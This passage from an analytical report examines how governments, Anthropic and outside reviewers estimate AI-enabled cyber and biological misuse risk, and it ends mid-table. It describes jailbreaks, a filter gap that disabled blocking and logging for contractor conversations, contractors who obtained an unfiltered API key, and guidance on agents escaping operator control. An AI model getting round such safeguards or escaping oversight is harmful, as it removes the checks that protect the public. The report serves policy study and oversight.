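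CAISI's published work also covers capabilities and weaknesses. In a letter of 30 June 2026, Senator Ted Budd mentions comparisons of Chinese and American models and a study of security flaws in DeepSeek's models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Neither institute appears to have explained why it doesn't publish a risk figure. One likely reason is the institutes' remit. AISI said from the beginning that its evaluations were early warnings, not meant to certify a system as safe or unsafe. It tracks cyber progress to help governments prepare, and the National Cyber Security Centre then advises businesses. Advice to install updates and control access doesn't require a precise estimate of damage. AISI also says its evidence does not show how AI would perform against defended, real-world systems, so it would need other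 evidence to estimate the harm.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in the United States. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Trump's order. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the pause to growing concern about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers.

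CAISI's pause had still not ended by November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Some of its work has still come out. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on AISI's blog a month after the reported pause. In October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the centre helped write guidance on AI agents that escape their operators' control.

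Also in October, the company Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. The roughly 30 models tested got about half of them right, and the best got about 67%. The benchmark is meant to show how much help a novice could get, but it doesn't measure what a novice would achieve with that help.

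The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the new American system because the NSA's director both sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch errors. The article proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Using them might make the classified assessments more reliable, but the public would still not see the results.

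The institutes' relations with developers may also affect what they publish. Under the executive order, the government's access to models comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. An institute that relies on voluntary access also has a reason to avoid publishing a damage figure that a developer would dispute, although there is no direct evidence that AISI or CAISI has held one back for this reason. CAISI's staff now informally report to a White House office, and critics quoted by AP fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

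CAISI has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and no permanent director. But cost is probably not what keeps it from producing a risk model. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios, at about $10,000 each, would take less than 1% of CAISI's annual budget.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union asks developers to estimate the risk themselves. Its AI Act has special rules for models with "systemic risk", which it identifies mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Under its safety and security chapter, developers who sign must model how each systemic risk could cause harm and estimate the probability and severity of that harm.

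This is close to what outside modellers try to do, but the code does not require numbers. A developer can give a percentage and an amount in euros, or use words such as "moderate". The verbal ratings that developers already publish could therefore be enough if they cover both probability and severity.

An April 2026 analysis by the law firm CMS, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, explains that signatories such as Anthropic must complete the assessment two weeks before they put a model on the European market. They can release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover, including for failing to give it access to a model for its own evaluation. AISI and CAISI cannot penalise developers for refusing access.

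This power may not cover the models that matter most. CMS thought it was unclear whether the law applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Anthropic could probably have relied on an exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exemption might also cover a purely internal system such as Anthropic's "Model 2".

In spring 2026, the European Commission seems to have had less access than the British and American governments. CMS could not establish whether the Commission's AI Office had seen Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that Anthropic was apparently withholding the model from the EU, while OpenAI had offered to discuss early access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Commission could not yet impose fines then.

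Signatories send their risk assessments to the AI Office, but the code asks them to publish at most a summary. If a developer estimated a probability and an amount of damage, European officials could compare those figures with an outside estimate, but the outside modellers might never see the developer's figures.

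## AI misuse in national risk registers and security assessments

Some parts of government publish probabilities for cyber and biological attacks, although neither AISI nor CAISI publishes a risk figure. National risk registers give emergency planners a rough likelihood and impact for each danger, and security agencies' threat assessments usually express probability in words. The officials who write these documents can use classified intelligence that nonprofits and universities lack, so their judgements would be a useful check on outside estimates if they separated AI's contribution from the rest of the risk.

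### How the British register works

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and omits some highly sensitive risks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, including floods, power cuts, pandemics and terrorist attacks.

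Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, explains that a department or other government body is responsible for each risk and judges its likelihood and impact. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local organisations then challenge its judgements.

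The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood as the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. The period is two years for malicious acts, because such threats change quickly, and five years for everything else. The register sorts likelihood into five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Impact also has five levels, from minor to catastrophic. Assessors consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services, and the most severe one determines the level.

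Leaving out extremes makes sense for planning, but it cuts the average death toll in the pandemic estimates that Righetti compared by more than half. The register and an outside model could therefore be based on the same evidence and still describe disasters of very different sizes.

### AI as a long-term trend and a factor in attacks

AI first appeared in the UK's national risk register in 2023, and Tech Monitor reported that the government had flagged it as a strategic risk. That edition did not rate the likelihood or impact of the risk. The Cabinet Office had decided to handle "chronic" risks, which gradually erode the economy or national security, through a separate process. The resulting *Chronic risks analysis* (UK government, 2025) covers 26 such risks, including the effects of AI's use and capability, and changes in cyber threats.

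In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI's challenges as a chronic risk.

The 2026 guide still classes AI as a chronic risk, but also treats it as a factor in sudden events. The officials responsible for each risk must show how chronic risks such as AI affect or worsen it. The guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate, make faster and more efficient, and put within reach of less skilled people. It has no similar example for biological attacks, although biological risks regularly top the register, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

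AI also influenced which risks the government added. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* announces seven new risks, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. It links these cyberattacks to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that all three have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. For the attack on data infrastructure, that means up to 200 deaths, 400 other casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

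An outsider can turn such an entry into a rough estimate of annual damage. A 5–25% chance over two years is about 2.5–13% a year, so if the attack cost £500 million, the expected damage would be £13–67 million a year. This estimate covers only the worst-case scenario, not smaller, more common attacks.

However, this estimate covers the whole risk, and an outside estimate of uplift requires AI's share of it. If AI had raised the two-year chance of an attack on a water company from 6% to 24%, the risk would have quadrupled but stayed in the same band. Comparing editions does not isolate AI's share either, because a new rating may reflect better information about an unchanged threat. The UK government says further evidence strengthened several of its assessments of terrorist and state threats in 2026.

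### Righetti's epidemic on the British scale

Righetti concludes that AI past his laboratory and planning thresholds would move epidemic terrorism into a more concerning category on a scale like the British one. Checking this requires converting his annual probabilities to the register's two-year period for malicious acts. If the annual probability *p* stays constant and the years are independent, then

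*chance of at least one epidemic in two years = 1 − (1 − p)²*

His baseline of 0.15% a year becomes 0.30%, and his estimate of 1.0% with AI becomes 1.99%, so AI moves the risk from the second-lowest band to the middle one. Without the conversion, the baseline would fall in the lowest band and the figure with AI exactly on the boundary between the second and third.

The medians from Righetti's reviewers give a surprising result on the same scale:

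| Estimate | Two-year chance at baseline | Two-year chance with AI | Increase in the annual figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Righetti | 0.30% (band 2) | 1.99% (band 3) | About seven times |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1999% (band 1) | 1.20% (band 3) | Six times |
| The six experts among them | 0.40% (band 2) | 1.20% (band 3) | Three times |

The reviewers as a group expected a smaller increase than Righetti, but their estimate moves up two bands because their baseline is just below a boundary. The six experts expected less than half Righetti's relative increase, and their estimate moves up one band, as his does.

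The second, third and fourth bands each cover a factor of five, so a sevenfold increase that starts in one of them must cross into a higher band. But a risk in the lowest band could rise from 0.001% to 0.19%, a factor of 190, without leaving it.

A single band also hides the uncertainty. Using the ends of Righetti's 90% intervals gives a two-year chance of 0.04% to 2.8% at baseline and 0.3% to about 24% with AI. The baseline could fall in any of the lowest three bands, and the figure with AI could fall in any of the middle three.

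Comparisons with natural disasters can mislead because the UK government assesses their likelihood over five years, but that of deliberate attacks over two. It gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance over five years, or about 1.0–5.6% a year. The low end of that annual range is almost the same as Righetti's 1.0% for AI-assisted terrorism, but the shorter period would put the deliberate epidemic in the 1–5% band. The pandemic scenario is also far more severe than many of Righetti's epidemics, since it assumes that half the population falls ill.

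His estimate has to match the register's scenario as well as its period. He counts epidemics anywhere in the world, while the register covers threats to Britain and its interests. If only half of his epidemics seriously affected Britain, the two-year chances would be 0.15%, in the lowest band, and just under 1%, in the second. He also counts every epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. If officials planned for a scenario so severe that only one in twenty of these epidemics matched it, the chances would be 0.015% and 0.10%. Both are in the lowest band, so the sevenfold increase would not be visible in the public register.

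The impact rating is uncertain for the same reason. Britain has just under 1% of the world's population. With a proportional share of the deaths, it would lose about 20,000 people in an epidemic that killed 2.5 million worldwide, but only about 85 in one that killed 10,000. Judged by deaths alone, the smaller epidemic would be no worse than the register's moderate cyberattack.

Righetti's claim about the category is therefore correct for his central figures, but the change in category is weak support for those figures because very different estimates can produce it and a different choice of scenario can remove it.

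### The NCSC's forecast to 2027

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, writes about AI misuse more directly. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, attaches a standard probability term to each judgement. British intelligence analysts share a "yardstick" that gives each term an approximate range:

| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Term | Approximate range |
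| --- | --- | --- |
| AI makes parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient, so threats become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| AI tools give a wider range of attackers the ability to break into systems | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or do not change | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
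| Somebody develops fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | 5% or less |

These terms express how confident the analysts are in a statement, not how much damage they expect. The NCSC expects AI to increase all four factors that are usually multiplied to estimate damage, namely the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the effectiveness of their methods and the impact. Its forecast is consistent with a 1% rise in each factor, which would increase expected damage by about 4%, and with a 50% rise in each, which would make expected damage about five times as high.

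SaferAI uses models to try to estimate the missing size of the risk, and its results partly match the NCSC's view of the causes. The NCSC expects AI to help novice criminals, from a low base, and SaferAI found the largest relative increase in risk for an amateur who commits email fraud. They disagree about the most capable states. The NCSC thinks only these states can use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. This is more convincing than SaferAI's doubtful estimate that AI reduces the damage from one such state's espionage.

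Unlike SaferAI, the NCSC also considers access. It expects skilled criminals to find ways around the safeguards on AI models and sell the resulting tools as a service. If so, many unskilled attackers could get unrestricted help without bypassing safeguards themselves. A modeller who multiplied the number of attackers by the share able to bypass safeguards would then underestimate the risk.

GovAI's survey on computer worms allows a cleaner comparison because experts estimated the probability of a defined event. The median expert gave a 12% chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026, or 41% if AI met the survey's condition. On the yardstick, that is a change from "highly unlikely" to "a realistic possibility", so these terms can show a large increase in the probability of a fairly likely event. They are much less useful for rare catastrophes, since Righetti's 0.15%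 and 1.0% would both be a "remote chance".

In January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In 2025, it used the same term for the increase in the frequency and intensity of threats. "Almost certainly" is the strongest term on the yardstick, so readers could not tell from the wording whether the analysts expected a faster increase than before.

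Later evidence has weakened the NCSC's 2025 judgement that automated attacks were "unlikely" more than its other judgements. Eleven months later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished its 32-step simulated attack without human help. A real attack would be harder, so this does not prove the NCSC wrong, but it is evidence for a higher probability than the analysts gave. Outside modellers should not use "unlikely" as a current estimate.

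The NCSC has since extended its forecasts to 2028. Its chief executive said in a 2026 speech that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In its November 2026 annual report, the agency called it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

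The NCSC's 80–90% chance of such use is compatible with the register's 5–25% chance of a severe cyberattack on the water system. One minor incident with AI-powered malware could make the NCSC's forecast come true, while the register's scenario causes deaths and takes months to recover from.

### New Zealand and the United States

New Zealand's cyber agency describes much the same danger without a probability scale. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) warns that AI models have shown they can find software flaws, and that attackers can use those flaws faster and on a larger scale than before. It also urges defenders to look for ways AI can help them. The document is advice for senior leaders and network defenders, meant to prompt action. A modeller could use it to identify factors that AI may change, but it gives no values for them.

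The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a rapid expert consultation called *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* in 2026. It has a separate four-page chapter on measurement, "Measuring Risk and Capability", which comes before the chapter on how AI affects attackers and defenders.

An older American assessment, the Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011, came much closer to providing the numbers that outside modellers want. It included five types of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack. Its section *Adversarial Events* explains that the estimates came from a terrorism risk model that the Department of Homeland Security had built. The model estimated the likelihood of each type of attack and the resulting deaths, injuries and economic losses. The model predates current concerns about AI, but a similar one, run with and without AI's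 effect on each factor, could serve as an official baseline.

Such numbers would not be reliable just because a government published them. Righetti lists a 2008 National Academies report among works debating whether quantitative methods suit terrorism at all. He also mentions a 2005 survey, associated with Senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. That is about 13% a year, almost 90 times Righetti's baseline. Most of the gap may be due to scope, since the survey covered any such attack and Righetti's estimate covers only epidemics started by lone attackers. But a reader who saw only the two percentages could easily think the experts disagreed about the same risk.

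### The sources behind official judgements

The NCSC says it combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Its 2025 assessment cites no outside quantitative model or developer's assessment, although "industry knowledge" may include what AI companies have told the NCSC. The guide to the British register describes expert panels and government assessors, and it also names no outside model or developer's assessment as a basis for its remarks on AI. The register's classified version may use such sources, but outsiders cannot check.

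Another parliamentary question was about the government's view of current risk modelling for frontier AI. In his answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) pointed to AISI and its work with the national security community. AISI's published tests measure capability rather than harm.

The 2011 American assessment shows that officials can base a national risk assessment on a quantitative model, but that model was the government's own. The outside estimates of AI misuse appear to draw on government assessments rather than inform them. Righetti uses the British register to interpret his results, but neither the register's guide nor the NCSC's assessment cites him.

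Officials may have little use for a precise estimate of AI's effect. The Cabinet Office says the register is meant for planning, not for predicting events. The government also prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as overloaded hospitals or a loss of power. A hospital needs roughly the same number of beds in an epidemic whether or not AI helped to cause it, so the band for the whole risk may be precise enough. Developers, however, need to know AI's share of the risk to decide how strong their safeguards should be, and the public register does not estimate that share.

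## Outside reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic tries to judge what AI adds to the danger, which the public registers leave out. It published the first report in February 2026 and the second on 14 August. Each report covers all of Anthropic's models together, including those it uses only internally, and their safeguards, whereas a system card covers one model at release. In February, Anthropic believed that its ratings of the chemical and biological weapons risk it adds would also hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices.

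### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 uses the same test as the Level 3 safeguards of 2025, whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, but covers only known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 covers more capable attackers, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, and novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

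In February, Anthropic gave both risks reassuring ratings, but for different reasons. The rating for known weapons depended on safeguards, because Anthropic thought its stronger models might already meet the threshold. The rating for novel weapons depended on the models' limited abilities. Anthropic had not extended its filters to all the relevant uses, because doing so could obstruct useful life sciences research.

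In its argument about safeguards, Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need weeks or months of detailed help, with dozens of questions, to make a biological weapon. It therefore worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly any question about weapons without making the answers much worse. Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak that had become public since it introduced its filters in May 2025. It pays up to $45,000 to anyone who reports a new one, and more than 100 hackers a month had taken part. They and other outside testers found jailbreaks, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped.

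The test results on novel weapons were mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on questions about creative biological engineering, while people with a PhD scored 0.14. But when experts with PhDs used the model to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus, their plans contained 5.6 critical errors on average, though the notes *RSP Evaluations* give 6.6 for the same model. Anthropic considers 1.8 or more enough to rule out the danger. In another trial, some experts found some of the AI-assisted work concerning, but no example concerned all of them. Anthropic does not say how many worried experts would have changed its conclusion.

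### Numbers an outsider could compare

The February chapters on these weapons contain no probability of an attack and no estimate of expected damage. Their figures for the size of a disaster come from past pandemics, such as an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. For novel weapons, Anthropic describes three steps: a well-funded group tries to develop one, succeeds, and then releases it on purpose or by accident. It calls each step plausible and the whole sequence "highly unlikely". Those words could describe an overall chance of 0.1%, if each step had a 10% chance given the one before, or 2.7%, if each had a 30% chance.

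Anthropic may have figures that it does not publish. It says in a footnote on how it prioritises dangers that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. This footnote and the unpublished model behind the Claude Opus 4 decision suggest that the company has at least occasionally done the same kind of calculation as the outside modellers.

The most useful published number is Anthropic's estimate of how often jailbreaks would be available. In an earlier analysis that the February report quotes, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". An outsider could try to combine this with Righetti's epidemic model, in which AI without safeguards raises the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. If 10–20% of would-be attackers got help from such AI, the annual probability would be about 0.24–0.32%.

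But the share of days with a working jailbreak is not the same as the share of attackers who get help. Someone who worked on a weapon for three months would have a working jailbreak on roughly 9 to 18 of those days. If a few long sessions are enough, almost every patient attacker gets the help, and the probability stays near 1.0%. If attackers need help nearly every day, it stays near 0.15%. Anthropic thinks sustained help matters much more, but says it cannot confidently rule out that a single session would be enough to write a useful plan.

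### How the ratings and a threshold changed

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk from known weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Risk from novel weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| What a model must do to reach CB-2 | "Significantly help" attackers | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |

The August ratings are as Webull reported them. "Low" is worse than "very low", so the rated risk from known weapons went up. It had not gone up in April, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of that model's system card, Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1 but still called the risk "very low but not negligible". Both judgments can be right if the safeguards are strong enough to offset the extra ability. The rating is then a poor guide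 to what the models can do, and a mistake about the safeguards matters a great deal.

Anthropic's rating for novel weapons stayed the same, but the threshold changed. In February, Anthropic concluded that its models could not significantly help the relevant attackers. By August, it had revised the threshold's wording, as it had planned to do when it released Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now thought its models might significantly help such attackers, but that they did not meet the new definition.

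The blogger Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic will neglect other ways AI could help people cause harm. He no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects the company to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model seems dangerous even without crossing one. That may lead to sensible decisions, but outsiders cannot predict them from the published rule and the test results. Mowshowitz would set a much higher bar for loosening a rule, especially when a release is pending.

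### The contractors without filters

Anthropic also had to correct its claims about its safeguards. It pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and uses the results in training. A gap in its biological filters affected all of these conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million exchanges by 50,000 people, according to The Next Web's account of the August report.

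The cause was a software flag that Anthropic intended only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and logging, so the conversations never reached anyone who monitors for misuse. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many of the vendors had no screening that could stop an attacker of the kind CB-1 describes. Anthropic admits that such a person could probably have found work with one of its vendors, for example testing models for weaknesses ("red-teaming").

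Anthropic's earlier documents gave a very different impression. In its May 2025 report on safeguards, Anthropic said it manually vetted the users it allowed to work without the filters. The February risk report listed these users: up to 10,000 at a large life sciences company, a few hundred others, and government users with security clearances. The contractors outnumbered the first two groups by almost five to one.

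After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

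The check was weakest against the most dangerous case, an attacker who had taken a red-teaming job. Dangerous questions would have been part of the work, so the attacker's conversations would have been among the 378. If staff drew their 30 from that group, they had only about an 8% chance of reading any particular one. The check also depends on how many dangerous conversations Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic is probably right that nothing serious happened, but the reason is that few people want to make such weapons and fewer would look for a contractor's job to do it, which would be just as true without the check.

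Anthropic learned of a second incident on the same platforms in April 2026, when an outsider reported that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software direct access to the models. The contractors could use Claude Mythos Preview without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. In February, the company had considered whether someone might get around the filters by stealing a trusted customer's key, and had called this unlikely.

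Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also thinks the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely. This second judgment may matter most to outside modellers, because it applies to safeguards that nobody has yet found to be faulty.

### Whether an outside model could have allowed for the gap

SaferAI's cyber models and Righetti's epidemic model assume that attackers have full use of the AI, so a missing filter does not change their estimates. Because these models leave out safeguards, they cannot estimate the risk from an AI model that has good ones.

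Estimates that include safeguards are more vulnerable to oversights. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that restricting a model like Mythos Preview to vetted customers would lower the added cyber damage from $67.9 billion a year to $0.32 billion. If an overlooked gap allowed even 1% of the unrestricted damage, it would add about $0.68 billion and triple the restricted estimate. A biological model with an equally optimistic assumption about access would have the same problem.

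The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey probably came closest to allowing for such a gap. Its experts gave a median estimate of 0.4% for the risk of an epidemic if developers protected their models against jailbreaks and sellers of synthetic DNA screened their customers. The experts could have considered that companies sometimes forget to switch a filter on, but we can't tell from the median whether they did.

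A modeller could have included the possibility explicitly by treating an unfiltered route as a second, independent way to get help. If jailbreaks alone give an attacker a 5% chance of access, a 5% chance of finding an unfiltered route raises the total to 9.75%, which nearly doubles the estimate of AI's added risk. But before August, outsiders had almost no evidence for estimating the chance of such a gap, and the February report would have encouraged them to set it near zero. In that report, when the gap had already lasted about nine months, Anthropic wrote that it expected filter failures to be rare and would treat one as somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak.

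Private access might not have helped much either, since Anthropic had not noticed the gap and could not have recorded it in internal documents. The company regularly sent identical test questions to its models through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that the filters blocked the same content everywhere, but it did not test the contractors' platforms. To find the gap, a reviewer would have had to ask for a list of every route to the models, or put a forbidden question to a model through a contractor's account.

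### What METR changed in the February report

METR reviewed a different part of the February report, on the risk that AI automates scientific research. Its review did not cover the chapters on chemical and biological weapons, but it shows what outside reviewers can do with private evidence.

Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research as very low. Its main evidence was a survey in which 16 employees judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of its follow-up conversations with employees, some internal monitoring results and an internal review of the report.

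METR found that the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Five of the 16 participants had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

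The original version of METR's review lists the miscount as a significant issue. The updated version omits it because METR expected Anthropic to correct the passage. METR also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its description of the survey, which had asked what the model could do with modest improvements to the software around it. Without that word, the result sounded more reassuring than it was.

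These corrections did not affect the rating, and METR's larger objections appear in both versions. One is that AI could dramatically speed up research before automating all of it. Another is that Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that AI research would be automated first. That assumption matters for biological weapons too, but METR said it lacked the expertise to examine it closely.

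METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Private access was necessary to discover the miscount. It also helped METR judge the level of risk, but METR relied more on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports of automated science after months of public use.

That kind of outside evidence is harder to get for weapons. If a model could automate research, many legitimate users would notice and talk about it, but someone who got a model's help with a biological weapon would keep quiet.

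### Reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1 from public evidence

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not reach the CB-2 threshold, using only what Anthropic had published. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed it, but they thought the tests would be too shallow for more powerful models.

The reviewers' main criticism was that the conclusion depended on the judgement of very few people. Anthropic's case rested mostly on experts who found that the model lacked strategic judgement and could not produce expert-level ideas. The reviewers thought fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If a model could give dangerous help but each expert had only a one in four chance of noticing it, the chance that all three would miss it is 0.75³, or 42%. With ten experts, it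 falls to about 6%.

The reviewers also doubted that one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, had shown the model's full ability. The human participants had up to two or three hours. The model had two hours of computer time for its tools, a graphics processor and one million tokens, which the reviewers priced at $50. They put the pay of a suitable scientist at $150–250 an hour. By these figures, the humans' time was worth $300–750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The reviewers' own estimate of the difference in resources was 2 to 10 times. A larger budget might have raised the model's score, and the reviewers asked Anthropic to publish how the score changes with the amount of computation.

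Anthropic could answer this criticism by running the test a few more times. The shortage of experts is harder to fix, and outsiders cannot make up for it by reading the published results more carefully. METR could see how Anthropic had arrived at its summary of the 16 employees' answers. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 could not examine the experts' judgements in this way, so they would have missed a similar mistake. Their agreement with Anthropic mainly shows that the company's conclusion follows from the evidence it chose to publish.

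They found the lack of an outside check on that evidence highly concerning. Anthropic had let outsiders assess an almost final version of Mythos 5.1 for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but it disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. At a minimum, the reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see all the unpublished data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cited a SecureBio report on a recent Anthropic risk report that describes this approach.

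### Who sets the terms

Anthropic decided what METR could see. Under their nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review. It could also veto publication entirely, but it did neither. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive information but not veto a review.

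SecureBio has published the terms on which it tests models for biological risks. It asks for versions without safeguards, chooses its own methods and controls what it writes. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but have no right to remove unfavourable results. SecureBio withholds details that could help an attacker. It also discloses whether the developer paid for the work.

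There are good reasons to let developers choose their reviewers. The unpublished evidence may include dangerous biological details and trade secrets, and few organisations can both judge it and protect it. A reviewer that the company trusts may also get more candid answers. A chosen reviewer can still be critical, as METR was when it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion.

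Relying on the same small pool of experts can weaken outside reviews, however. SecureBio advised Anthropic on its biological threat models and helped build several of the tests in the February report. This makes it unusually well qualified to review Anthropic's reasoning, but it may also miss any route to harm that the threat models omit. Reviewers who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism, although there is no sign that METR did so.

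What gets reviewed may matter more than who reviews it. METR spent more than seven weeks on the chapter about automated research, but the mistaken claim about filters was in a chapter it did not examine. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* complains that companies often define the scope of outside tests themselves and are not obliged to act on the findings. It proposes that the American government require independent biological tests for every model it buys or uses. Developers who submit their models and fix the problems would get some protection from lawsuits.

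When Anthropic showed METR the full text of its 2025 pilot report, it asked whether the redactions were appropriate. It did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the February chapter on automated research. The biological chapter has several redactions, including one of the eight ways Anthropic thinks an attacker might get persistent help from its models. Outside modellers cannot include that route in their estimates, and the public has no independent opinion on whether Anthropic needed to redact it.

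For the August report, Anthropic tried an internal alternative, giving Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asking it to look for omissions and misleading claims. In 24 minutes, the model produced a review that called the section it assessed candid but criticised the company for redacting an entire incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published the criticism, though the incident stayed secret. The model had access to far more than METR did, but it is Anthropic's own product.

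Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints members of the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report, so the decision need not be left to Anthropic's managers. The Next Web and Mowshowitz both note that the Trust did not request a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time.

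## Who funds and staffs the outside modellers

Outside estimates of misuse risk come from a small pool of people and organisations. SaferAI, GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) produced most of the figures, drawing on tests and studies from SecureBio and RAND. These five organisations share donors, and people who worked on one estimate often advised on another. Agreement between the estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

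### Where the money comes from

All five have received support from at least one of two donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, gives through a process run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large American grant-maker.

| Organisation | Part in the estimates | Published funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
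| SaferAI | Nine models of cyberattack | Tallinn: $95,000 (2024), $311,000 (2025) |
| GovAI | Estimates for epidemics and computer worms | Tallinn: $756,000 (2025). Open Philanthropy: $4.4 million (November 2024 and February 2025) |
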